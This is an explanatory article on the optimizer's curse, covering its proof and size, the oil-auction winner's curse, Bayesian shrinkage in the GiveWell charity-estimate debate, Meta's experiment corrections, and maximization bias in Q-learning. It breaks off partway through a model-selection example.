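# The optimizer's curse: why the best-looking option is usually overestimated

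## Why the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high

The optimizer's curse arises when someone compares several options using noisy estimates of their value and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option is worth less than its estimate, even if every individual estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They also proposed a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. The effect occurs in corporate budgeting, comparisons between charities, and computer programs that learn by taking the action with the highest estimated value.

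The forecast for the chosen option can be too high even when the choice was right, meaning that no better option was available. If three projects are equally good, a company loses nothing by picking the one with the highest estimate, but it will probably run short if it budgets on that estimate.

### The theorem and its proof

Smith and Winkler imagine an analyst who evaluates several projects and recommends one. Each project i has a *true value*, μ(i), which is the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. The analyst does a more limited analysis, which might cost $50,000 when the complete one would cost millions, and arrives at a *value estimate*, V(i). A project's eventual outcome can differ from its true value. For example, an oil prospect with a true value of $10 million may still come up dry. Over many decisions this luck cancels out,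 but the gap between estimates and true values remains.

An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors average zero, whatever the true values are. In symbols, E[V(i) | μ(1), …, μ(n)] = μ(i). An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one case. An article in Pharmaceutical Executive about valuing drugs that have just finished mid-stage trials, where estimates always vary widely, uses archery to distinguish random error from bias. An unsteady hand scatters arrows all around the bullseye, while a misaligned sight sends a tight cluster off to one side.

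Suppose the analyst repeated the whole study many times, with new errors each time. Project A's estimate would be too high in some repetitions and too low in others, and these errors would average out to zero. But the analyst is more likely to recommend A when its error is high, so A's average error is positive across the repetitions in which it is recommended. The *expected disappointment* is the average amount by which the chosen project's estimate exceeds its true value, and the optimizer's curse is the fact that this average is positive.

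The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives it as a chain of two inequalities. Let i* be the project with the highest estimate and j the project with the highest true value. The analyst knows which project i* is, but not which is j. Then:

V(i*) − μ(i*) ≥ V(i*) − μ(j) ≥ V(j) − μ(j)

The first inequality holds because μ(j) is the highest true value, so subtracting it instead of μ(i*) cannot leave more. The second holds because V(i*) is the highest estimate, so replacing it with V(j) cannot raise the result. Which project is j depends only on the true values, so unbiasedness applies to j, and V(j) − μ(j) averages zero over the errors. Therefore E[V(i*) − μ(i*)] ≥ 0. Unbiasedness cannot be applied to i* in the same way, because the errors help determine which project i* is. The argument does not require normal distributions, independent errors or equally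 precise estimates.

A little algebra brings out the two harms:

V(i*) − μ(i*) = [V(i*) − V(j)] + [V(j) − μ(j)] + [μ(j) − μ(i*)]

The middle bracket averages zero. The last is the true value the decision maker loses by choosing i* when j was better. The first is the margin by which the winning estimate exceeds the estimate of the best project, which creates a false expectation but loses no true value. So the average loss from wrong choices cannot exceed the expected disappointment, and it may be far smaller.

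The disappointment is zero only if both of those brackets are always zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) says this requires being certain to pick the best option, and that any chance of a wrong choice leads to disappointment on average. When several projects tie for the highest true value, choosing any of them is right, but the disappointment is still positive because the winning estimate tends to be higher than the estimate of any one of them named in advance.

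### How large the disappointment is

In the simplest case, every project has the same true value, zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The winning estimate is then the largest of the errors, and its average is the expected disappointment. With two projects, the larger error is the mean of the two plus half the distance between them. The mean averages zero, so the expected disappointment is the average of half the distance, which is 1/√π, or 0.56. With three projects it is 0.85. It reaches 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, according to figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reprints. With 30 it is about two standard deviations, a figure that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence.

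The average overestimate is proportional to the size of the errors. If three projects are each worth $10 million and the estimates have a standard deviation of $2 million, the highest estimate will average $11.7 million. It will also be too high most of the time. It falls below $10 million only if all three estimates do, which happens one time in eight. With ten projects, that happens about once in a thousand times.

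Each additional option increases the expected overestimate, though by less than the one before, so a more thorough search makes the forecast for the chosen option worse. This is no reason to search less, because if the true values differ, looking at more options will usually also turn up a better one.

Differences between the true values reduce the disappointment because they make the best project easier to identify. Smith and Winkler considered three projects with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The disappointment figures they originally published for this case were wrong. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the figures in their *Correction to* the article. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes.

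| Separation Δ | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The correction changes the size of the effect but not its direction. At a separation of 1.0, where each project differs from the next by as much as a typical estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original article. Moderate differences between options therefore reduce the disappointment much less than the original article suggested. The projects have to lie about two standard deviations apart before the disappointment falls to a quarter of its initial size.

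The last column also roughly shows how the two harms divide. At zero separation, the whole 0.85 is forecasting error, and the choice loses no value. At 1.0, the analyst misses the best project 27% of the time, and each miss loses at least one unit of true value, so wrong choices account for at least 0.27 of the 0.54. Smith and Winkler attribute their mistake only to an error in the simulation model. The old column is close to what one gets by subtracting the best project's true value, instead of the chosen project's, from the winning estimate. That calculation would leave out exactly the value lost through wrong choices.

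All these figures assume that the errors are independent, but in practice they often are not. Several strategies for one research project may rely on the same guess about the chance of technical success, and plans for developing an oil field may all use the same estimate of the oil in the ground. If the shared figure is too high, it raises every estimate based on it and doesn't favor any option over the others.

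Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount d. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is then too high by d. The other 25% of the time, both are low, so the winner's estimate is too low by d. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore too high by 0.75d − 0.25d = 0.5d. If the errors always move together, both estimates are high half the time and low the other half, so the winner's average error is zero. Negative correlation increases the average error. If one estimate is high whenever the other is low, the winner's estimate is too high by d every time.

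Normally distributed errors behave the same way. For two equally good options whose errors have correlation ρ, the expected disappointment is √((1 − ρ)/π) standard deviations, which is 0.56 for independent errors, 0.40 at a correlation of one half and zero at a correlation of one. Correlation reduces only the disappointment that comes from picking the highest estimate. A firm that overrates the oil in its field will still be badly disappointed whichever plan it picks.

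### Earlier discoveries of the effect

Smith and Winkler named the curse and gave a general proof of it, but people had encountered it well before. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, published the best-known early account in 1971. Thaler (1988) describes their work in *The Winner's Curse*. The engineers had noticed that oil companies were earning far less than they intended on drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Excluding the cheap land bought before 1950, the returns were lower than a local credit union would have paid. Companies won these leases in sealed-bid auctions, and the engineers argued that the winner tended to be the company that had most overestimated the tract's value. Estimates varied widely enough for this to happen. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids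 only $370 million.

*On Competitive Bidding* (1975) formally modeled the engineers' hypothesis, restating it as the claim that a company's estimates may be right on average over all the tracts it bids for and still be too high for the tracts it wins. The model supported the hypothesis under more general conditions than the engineers had considered.

The oil companies' losses are less certain. Thaler reports two later studies of the Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found that 62% of 1,223 leases were dry and that the average lease lost $192,128 in present value. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, found that the companies made a profit, but also calculated that 12 of 18 large bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. Both sets of results are consistent with companies overestimating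 the value of the leases, whether or not they lost money overall.

Keith Brown's 1974 note on capital investment extended the argument from auctions to choices inside a single firm. If a company considers many projects and adopts a few, Thaler explains, the revenues of the adopted ones will tend to fall short of projections, even when the projections are unbiased for the full set. This is the optimizer's curse, though it did not yet have that name. Harrison and March made the point about organizations in general in 1984. They used the term *postdecision surprise* for the difference between what a decision brings and what the decision maker expected, and showed that surprises will be unpleasant on average wherever uncertainty is great or the alternatives are many. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better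 the person it hires, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

A related result appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's article. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had been working independently on decision trees, diagrams that alternate between chance events and choices. In their problem, chance puts the decision maker into one of many situations, each with two options of uncertain payoff. Someone who picks the option with the higher estimate in each situation, then averages those estimates to value the whole tree, will value it too highly. Averaging over many situations does not remove the error, because selection biases the estimate upward in every one of them. Gelman uses the term "optimizer's curse" for this overvaluation, not for bad decisions.

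### The winner's curse, regression to the mean and optimism

The optimizer's curse is closely related to the *winner's curse* of the oil auctions, and some authors use the two names interchangeably. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, and the auction selects the highest bid, which usually comes from someone with a high estimate. In Smith and Winkler's setting, one decision maker estimates the value of many objects and chooses among them. Thaler distinguishes a milder version of the winner's curse, in which the object is worth less than the winner estimated, from a harsher one, in which it is worth less than the winner paid. The mathematics of the milder version is essentially the same as that of the optimizer's curse.

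In the harsher version, the bids set the price, so an overestimate can directly lose the winner money. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, produced it in the classroom. They had 419 business students bid for jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The students also did not bid more cautiously as the number of rivals rose from 3 to 25, although beating more rivals is stronger evidence of having overestimated.

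A project analyst can see all the competing estimates, while a bidder has to reason about rivals' hidden ones, but overestimation can occur even without rivals. Oil & Gas Journal's *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties* quotes Capen and his colleagues as saying that a buyer can offset overvalued properties with undervalued ones and do well on average only when there is no competition. That holds for a buyer who takes every property on the list, but one who takes only the most promising properties still tends to select those whose value has been overestimated.

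*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an extreme measurement to overstate how extreme the thing measured really is. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, used it to explain why managers demand unusually high projected returns before they approve a project. A very high profit estimate usually reflects both a very good project and an upward error, so a second, independent estimate would tend to be lower. Very low estimates tend to be too pessimistic, but firms reject those projects, so their better-than-expected results never offset the disappointments from approved ones.

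Regression to the mean accounts for much of the curse in practice, but the two are not the same. Regression affects extreme estimates at both ends, whether or not anyone makes a choice, and it assumes that the projects come from a population with a mean. Smith and Winkler's theorem applies only when someone chooses an option based on the estimates, but it holds for any fixed list of true values and doesn't require a population.

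Executives who blame their evaluators for recurring disappointment would see it even if the evaluations were unbiased, according to INFORMS's announcement of a talk on project selection, *The Optimizer’s and Winner’s Curses*. Disappointed managers tend to blame optimism first. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman in which 80% of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these, 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience, and both may well be common.

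In principle, a firm could tell an optimistic forecaster from an honest one by comparing forecasts with results for every project it evaluated. The optimist's forecasts would be too high on average across the whole list, while the honest forecaster's would be too high only for the projects the firm picked. But firms seldom learn what a rejected project would have earned, and on the picked projects alone the two forecasters can look much alike.

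## Bayesian shrinkage and the dispute over charity estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting every estimate before choosing. Before seeing any estimates, the analyst specifies a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values of projects of this kind. The analyst also states how large the errors in the estimates tend to be. Bayes' rule combines both with the estimates to give each project a *posterior mean*, its expected true value given this information. The analyst then picks the project with the highest posterior mean.

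### The formula and why it works

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m, and the errors are normal, independent and average zero. A project with estimate V then has the posterior mean

αV + (1 − α)m, where α = 1/(1 + (error SD / true-value SD)²)

and SD stands for standard deviation. An estimate without error has an α of 1 and stays where it is. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, α is one half, and the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean. This movement is called *shrinkage*. When all projects have the same true value, as in the simplest case of the previous section, α is zero and every estimate shrinks all the way to that value.

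The proof that this removes the expected disappointment is even shorter than the proof of the curse. Let r(i) be the posterior mean of project i, given the full set of estimates V, and let k be the project for which it is highest. Once the estimates are known, so is k, and the expected true value of k is r(k) by definition. The gap between them therefore averages zero for every possible set of estimates. By the law of total expectation, it also averages zero overall:

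E[r(k) − μ(k)] = E[r(k) − E[μ(k) | V]] = 0

An unbiased estimate is right on average for fixed true values, but choosing an option because its estimate is high makes that estimate too high on average. A posterior mean is the average true value given the estimates, so using those estimates to choose an option does not bias it. This does not require normal distributions. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also maximizes the expected true value given those estimates, so it addresses wrong choices as well as wrong forecasts.

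Shrinkage is guaranteed to remove the bias only if the prior is right, and then only on average over that prior. The shrunken estimate for a truly outstanding project will usually be too low.

Suppose the true values of charities, in lives saved per million dollars, have a prior mean of 0 and an SD of 100. An estimate of 250 with an error SD of 50 has an α of 0.8 and shrinks to 200. An estimate of 600 with an error SD of 200 has an α of 0.2 and shrinks to 120, so the charity that looked more than twice as good is the worse choice. Because the charities share a prior, equally reliable estimates would have had the same α, and shrinkage would have corrected the forecasts without changing their order.

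In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated charities with these numbers 10,000 times. With 30 charities, each with an error SD of 50, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or around 25%. The charity with the top estimate was the best one slightly more than half the time. Shrinkage did not change the ranking, but it made overestimates and underestimates equally common.

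In another run, titotal gave 15 "speculative" charities an error SD of 200 and kept the smaller errors for the other 15, the "grounded" ones. All 30 true values came from the same distribution. Picking the highest raw estimate meant picking a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Always picking the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives. The shrinkage formula corrects for the larger errors by multiplying grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. The highest of 15 estimates averages about 194 for the grounded charities and 388 for the speculative ones, so the expected true values are 155 and 78. After shrinkage, the highest estimate belonged to a grounded charity 90% of the time, and picking it was right 75% of the time.

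The result depends on the true values of the speculative charities varying no more than those of the others. If their true values were also spread four times as widely, α would be 0.8 for both kinds. Certainty also has no value in itself, since, as titotal notes, one can be very sure that buying an Xbox for oneself will save no lives.

### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied shrinkage to charitable giving in a 2011 GiveWell post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He argued against ranking charities by rough estimates of the good each dollar does without adjusting for how rough those estimates are. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the donor organization Giving What We Can, replied that this was an objection to using unadjusted estimates of expected value, not to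 maximizing expected value.

Karnofsky begins with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. The restaurants would score 3.97 and 4.70 by that formula. This is shrinkage with α = v/(v + 10), where v is the number of reviews.

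For charities, the argument runs as follows:

1. An estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness is a noisy measurement, so a donor should combine it with a prior.
2. Experience of what actions usually achieve supplies the prior. Karnofsky models it as a normal distribution with mean 0, the value of an average donation, and SD 1.
3. The error in a rough estimate is as large as the estimate. If someone claims a value of X, the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error SD is X.
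4. The posterior mean is therefore X/(X² + 1).

The last step is to apply the shrinkage formula with α = 1/(1 + X²). The posterior mean reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the claim is one standard deviation (X = 1), then falls as the claim grows, to 0.10 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

Karnofsky applies this to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to use magic to harm X people, an unimaginably large number, unless given a few dollars. To someone who gives the threat a 0.01% chance of being real, the expected harm is 0.0001X, and the stranger can make this outweigh the money by naming a large enough X. Karnofsky's formula gives the threat a weight of just under 1/X, which shrinks as X grows. He likewise criticizes donors who multiply a doubtful estimate by 10% or 20% to be cautious, because a fixed discount ignores how unreliable the estimate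 is and how far it lies from the prior.

Later that year, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky considered several independent estimates that agree. If K estimates all equal X, each with an error SD of X, their combined error SD is X/√K, and the posterior mean can be as high as √K/2. With sixteen estimates the maximum is 2, four times the maximum with one. A donor with poor information therefore gains more from checking a charity in independent ways than from finding a charity with a bigger claim. Karnofsky did not want donors to apply the formula. He thought that writing down his prior would leave out most of what he knew, and he trusted his intuitions more than the model.

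### The normal prior and the growing error

A normal prior makes very large true values practically impossible. Commenting on GiveWell's blog, Carl Shulman pointed out that under such a prior, the chance that a charity lies more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Someone who held this prior could not believe in the benefits of smallpox vaccination even in hindsight.

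*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) extended the objection on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Karnofsky had also posted his argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI, funded the essay. The institute had a stake in the answer because the case for such charities rests on very large claimed benefits.

Kaas credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, with an objection to one of Karnofsky's illustrations, which combines the standard prior with an estimate of 10 and an error SD of 1. Under those assumptions, the probability of an estimate that high is less than one in a trillion, so anyone who sees one should doubt the assumptions rather than accept the average, 5. The objection doesn't apply to the mugging case, because an estimate of 10 is unremarkable when the error SD is also 10.

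Karnofsky agreed that the normal prior was unrealistic and suggested a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution. Kaas replied that this weakens the conclusion, because high values then contribute more to the average. The conclusion still holds, though. If the log of the value has an SD of 1, and the error in the log still grows with the claim, the expected value peaks at about 2.2 times the median charity's value as the claim increases. It then falls toward 1.65 times, which is the average under the prior.

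Larger claims count for less because the model assumes that the error SD grows in proportion to the claim, X. If the error SD stayed fixed, the posterior mean would rise steadily with X, even under a normal prior. Ord suggested that the error might grow only with the square root of X, in which case the posterior mean is X/(1 + X), which rises toward 1 as X grows. Karnofsky answered that, for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the right figure is zero or worse should stay about the same however large the claim, which requires the error to grow in proportion. That is reasonable for a stranger's threat, where the number is invented, but much less so for a calculation built on measured infection rates and known prices.

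The shape of the prior still determines how much evidence a large claim needs. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of a value above X falls faster than X rises. Kaas worked through a case in which it does, using a heavy-tailed prior, which makes extreme values far more common than a normal distribution would. In his example, one charity in 1,000 saves more than 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves more than 100,000. The larger claim is 100 times as valuable but starts out 1,000 times less probable, so evidence ten times as strong would make up the difference in expected value. If the probability falls more slowly than X rises, the expected value is infinite before any evidence arrives, which brings back the mugging problem.

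Kaas accepts Karnofsky's basic point and illustrates it with an example that doesn't use a bell curve. An invention has a 50% chance of being worth 1, a one in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worth 0. An analysis that is right half the time, and otherwise gives one of these three values at random, estimates that the invention is worth 100. That result raises the invention's expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54. In the comments, Kaas acknowledges that Karnofsky rejected only arguments based on the mere possibility of a huge benefit, and did not dismiss every charity that works on threats to humanity's survival.

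Kaas also objects that whoever produced an estimate may already have discounted results that looked too good to be true. Shrinking the estimate again would then count the same skepticism twice. This objection applies directly to GiveWell's later work.

### Where a charity evaluator's prior comes from

Christian Smith, who had been the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, doubts that evaluators can find a usable prior. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), he accepts the Bayesian correction for organizations with long records of both predicted and measured values, but most charitable programs have no such records. He argues that evaluators can't solve this by assuming that all outcomes are equally likely, because ignorance is not a probability distribution. When he tries to estimate the chance that someone will emulate a whole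 human brain on a computer in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. He also argues against Karnofsky that if an intuition really amounted to a prior, the person who had it could draw the curve and do the calculation.

The answers depend heavily on the prior. Commenting on Karnofsky's first post for GiveWell, David Barry started from a rough figure of $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that only 5% of such charities do better. If cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of them, a typical one spends about $4,500 to save a life. If it varies by a factor of 10, a typical one spends about $260.

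Evaluators can also misjudge the errors. As titotal points out, they never see the true values, only estimates that mix real differences with mistakes. If the estimate of 600 above had an error SD of 200 but an evaluator assumed 50, they would forecast 480 lives instead of 120. Overstating the errors makes the forecast too low and may lead evaluators to reject a good charity. Evaluators also overcorrect if they treat errors shared by several estimates as independent.

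Leaving out the prior does not solve the problem, because taking an estimate at face value means setting α to 1, as if the estimate contained no error. Christian Smith recommends programs that look good under several different models and programs whose results donors can observe, which is a way to discount unreliable estimates without calculating by how much.

Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work, proposed a way to rank programs without a prior for cost-effectiveness. GiveWell's December 2023 reply, *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, summarizes the proposal. The evaluator gives each input a range of possible values, draws from these ranges many times to get a distribution for the final result, and ranks programs by a low percentile of that distribution, such as the 20th. The two charities from the earlier example show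 how this can go wrong.

| | Grounded charity | Speculative charity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate (error SD) | 250 (50) | 600 (200) |
| Posterior mean | 200 | 120 |
| 20th percentile, using the raw estimate | 208 | 432 |
| 20th percentile, after shrinkage | 162 | 45 |

The rule still favors the wrong charity when it is applied to the raw estimates. If it is applied after shrinkage, it ranks the charities correctly but penalizes uncertainty a second time, which hurts the speculative charity most.

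GiveWell rejected the rule because of this double penalty, saying that it already adjusts the inputs to its models. For example, long-run follow-ups of one trial found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10%. GiveWell multiplies this by 0.13, leaving 1.3%, because no other study has replicated the result and it seems too large given the modest effects on schooling. By contrast, GiveWell makes almost no adjustment to the evidence for seasonal malaria drugs because that evidence comes from several well-conducted trials. GiveWell adjusts inputs because its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a final cost-effectiveness figure is.

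Adjusting each input separately works in principle because GiveWell's models mostly multiply inputs together, and if the inputs are independent, the product of their posterior means is the posterior mean of the product. Choosing the best program then requires no further correction. But GiveWell found inputs that it had not adjusted properly. Its model reduced the benefit of mosquito nets for insecticide resistance by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighboring Nigeria, based on tests so noisy that results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell planned to fix this and to publish ranges alongside its best guesses. For nets in Uganda, its best guess was 18 times the cost-effectiveness of giving people cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27. It also acknowledged that it cannot tell whether its discounts are right, because it does not observe the true values.

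titotal agrees that a further correction on top of the 0.13 would be a mistake but is not fully convinced by the defense. GiveWell seems to adjust each program in isolation, ignoring its own selection among them, and then to treat the results as equally valid even if one remains far more uncertain. If the adjusted figures really are posterior means, neither point matters, because selection cannot bias them. The worry is justified if the informal discounts are too small for the programs with the weakest evidence, and nobody has the data to rule that out. The number of options makes any such error more serious: GiveWell (2024) describes sorting through hundreds of funding opportunities.

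Explicitly correcting for the optimizer's curse could change which charities receive money. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* describes a rough attempt that uses a normal prior. After the correction, New Incentives, which offers cash to encourage childhood vaccination, fell from second to fourth among GiveWell's top charities. The order did not change when the calculation included only an eighth of the estimated uncertainty, so an analysis that covers just a few inputs could miss the problem. The author considers a normal prior unrealistic and no longer endorses all of the post's arguments.

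### Meta's experiments

Meta has the records of past experiments that charity evaluators lack. Its product teams test changes in randomized experiments and launch those with good enough results, so the measured effects of launched changes are too high on average. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, using a prior whose spread comes from past experiments.

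They set the prior mean to zero because most changes have small effects. To find the prior's standard deviation (SD), they estimate the size of each experiment's sampling error from its data. Across many experiments, the variance of the measured effects is the variance of the true effects plus that of the errors, so subtracting the error variance leaves the variance of the true effects. If the measured effects had an SD of 112 and the errors an SD of 50, the true effects would have an SD of about 100.

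A single normal prior shrinks rare large successes too much, so the researchers give estimates far from zero a wider prior. They replace the prior variance τ with (V² + τ)/4, where V is the estimate. If true values have an SD of 100 and errors an SD of 50, an estimate of 250 becomes 220 instead of 200, and one of 1,000 becomes 990 instead of 800. Karnofsky's model instead discounts the most extreme claims the most. Both approaches can be reasonable, because the sampling error in an experiment is known and need not grow with the result. However, the Meta method uses each estimate to set that estimate's prior, so the proof of zero disappointment does not cover it.

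In the researchers' simulations, ordinary shrinkage left no average bias in the selected experiments when the prior was right. When the true effects were very heavy-tailed, it did worse than no correction, while the hybrid method still improved on the raw estimates.

They also compared the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. The average gap between the estimate and the repeat result was 0.00128 without correction. Ordinary shrinkage reduced it by 12%, to 0.00112, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%, to 0.00101. These figures include both overestimates and underestimates, and the researchers don't report how much of the upward bias disappeared. In a shorter version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) add that the 90% intervals had 92% coverage without correction and 91% with either method.

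Repeating every experiment would avoid the need for a prior but would cost too much. Mudd and colleagues warn that even with a good prior, shrinkage alone will not remove the bias if a team tests one change several times and analyzes only the tests that passed. In that case, they say, the team also has to model how the tests were selected.

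## The same bias in Q-learning, model selection and leaderboards

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Some agents pick the action with the highest estimated value thousands of times and learn from that estimate each time, so one overestimate leads to others.

### How Q-learning spreads an overestimate

In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking each action a in each state s. The true value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come.

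Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It computes a target,

r + γ × (the highest estimate among the actions in s′)

and moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward it. The reward really happened, but the other term is the largest of the agent's own noisy estimates, so it is too high on average. This is *maximization bias*, the optimizer's curse inside a learning algorithm.

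Imagine an agent at a fork. The right-hand path pays a certain 0.5 and ends the game. The left-hand path pays nothing and leads to a room with ten levers, each worth 0 on average. The agent has tried each lever only a few times, so its estimates have independent errors, spread evenly between −1 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the error travels like this:

1. In the room, the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.82. For m such estimates the average is (m − 1)/(m + 1), as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove.
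2. When the agent goes left, its target averages 0 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74, so its estimate for the left-hand path climbs toward 0.74. The true value is 0.
3. Since 0.74 is more than 0.5, the agent now prefers the left-hand path and loses 0.5 each time it takes it.
4. An action that leads to the fork gets a target of 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.66, when the correct figure is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The overestimate doesn't lead to a worse choice of lever inside the room, because all the levers are equally good, but it makes the agent take the wrong path at the fork. If the estimates for both paths were too high by the same amount, the agent would still go right.

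With enough experience, an agent that stores its estimates in a table will learn the true values, but this can take a very long time. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt had an agent play roulette with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Each bet loses about 5 cents on average, so the best action is to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every bet, Q-learning still valued each one at more than $20 under one standard schedule for reducing the size of the updates, and at just under $10 under a better schedule.

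### Double Q-learning and its descendants

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and uses each new experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. To update A, the agent finds the action with the highest estimate in A for the next state, but uses B's estimate of that action in the target. It updates B the same way, with the roles swapped. B's estimates come from different experiences, so an action that is overestimated in A is no more likely than any other to have a high error in B. In the roulette experiment, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning.

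This is a form of *sample splitting*, which means choosing an option with one set of data and estimating its value with another, independent set. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that it works. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate in data set A. Then:

E[V_B(i*) − μ(i*)] = Σ P(i* = i) × E[V_B(i) − μ(i)] = 0

Whichever option A selects, B's estimate of it is unbiased, and A's errors reveal nothing about B's.

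The method can still underestimate, because Q-learning needs the value of the best action and A may pick a different one. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and A picks the worse one 20% of the time. B's estimate of the selected action then averages 0.8. This equals the average value of the selected actions, so there is no expected disappointment, but it is less than the best action's value of 1. Van Hasselt proves that the method underestimates in this way whenever A has any chance of picking an inferior action.

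Researchers did not know at first whether this bias mattered in larger problems. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, replaced the table with a neural network. The games were deterministic, so random rewards could not cause errors in its value estimates, but the network's approximations could. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its future rewards in all 49 games they tested. DQN already kept an older copy of its network to stabilize the training targets, so they used the current network to choose each action and the older copy to estimate its value. They called this method Double DQN.

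On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the median score across the games rose from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%. In Asterix, where DQN's scores had fallen just as its value estimates rose sharply, the score improved from 70% to 180%. But DQN already played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating values, so inflated values do not always lead to worse play.

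Double DQN did not get rid of the bias. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured it in 57 Atari games and found overestimation in all but one, Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN checks the current network's estimates against an older copy of the network, which is a poor independent check because it shares many of the same errors. Their method trains two sets of estimates, each using the other to value its chosen actions. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47, and its typical score was 31% higher overall.

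The two sets of estimates still shared most of one network. Splitting them into separate networks removed more of the overestimation, often so much that the estimates became too low, and the improvement over Double DQN fell to 23%. In a smaller set of games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each network its own half of the stored experience, which left each with less to learn from. Overestimation fell again, but the agent played substantially worse.

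Other remedies work with estimates that are partly dependent. Averaging several overestimates reduces the noise but cannot completely remove the bias, since the average of positive biases is still positive. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) instead keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest, which counteracts the upward bias from taking the maximum.

### Choosing the best of many models

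Anyone who trains several models and keeps the one with the highest test score is also choosing among noisy estimates. Suppose 20 models, each truly 80% accurate, take the same test of 1,000 questions. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average 1.87 standard deviations above 80%, or about 82.4%, but the model that earned it will average 80% on a new test.

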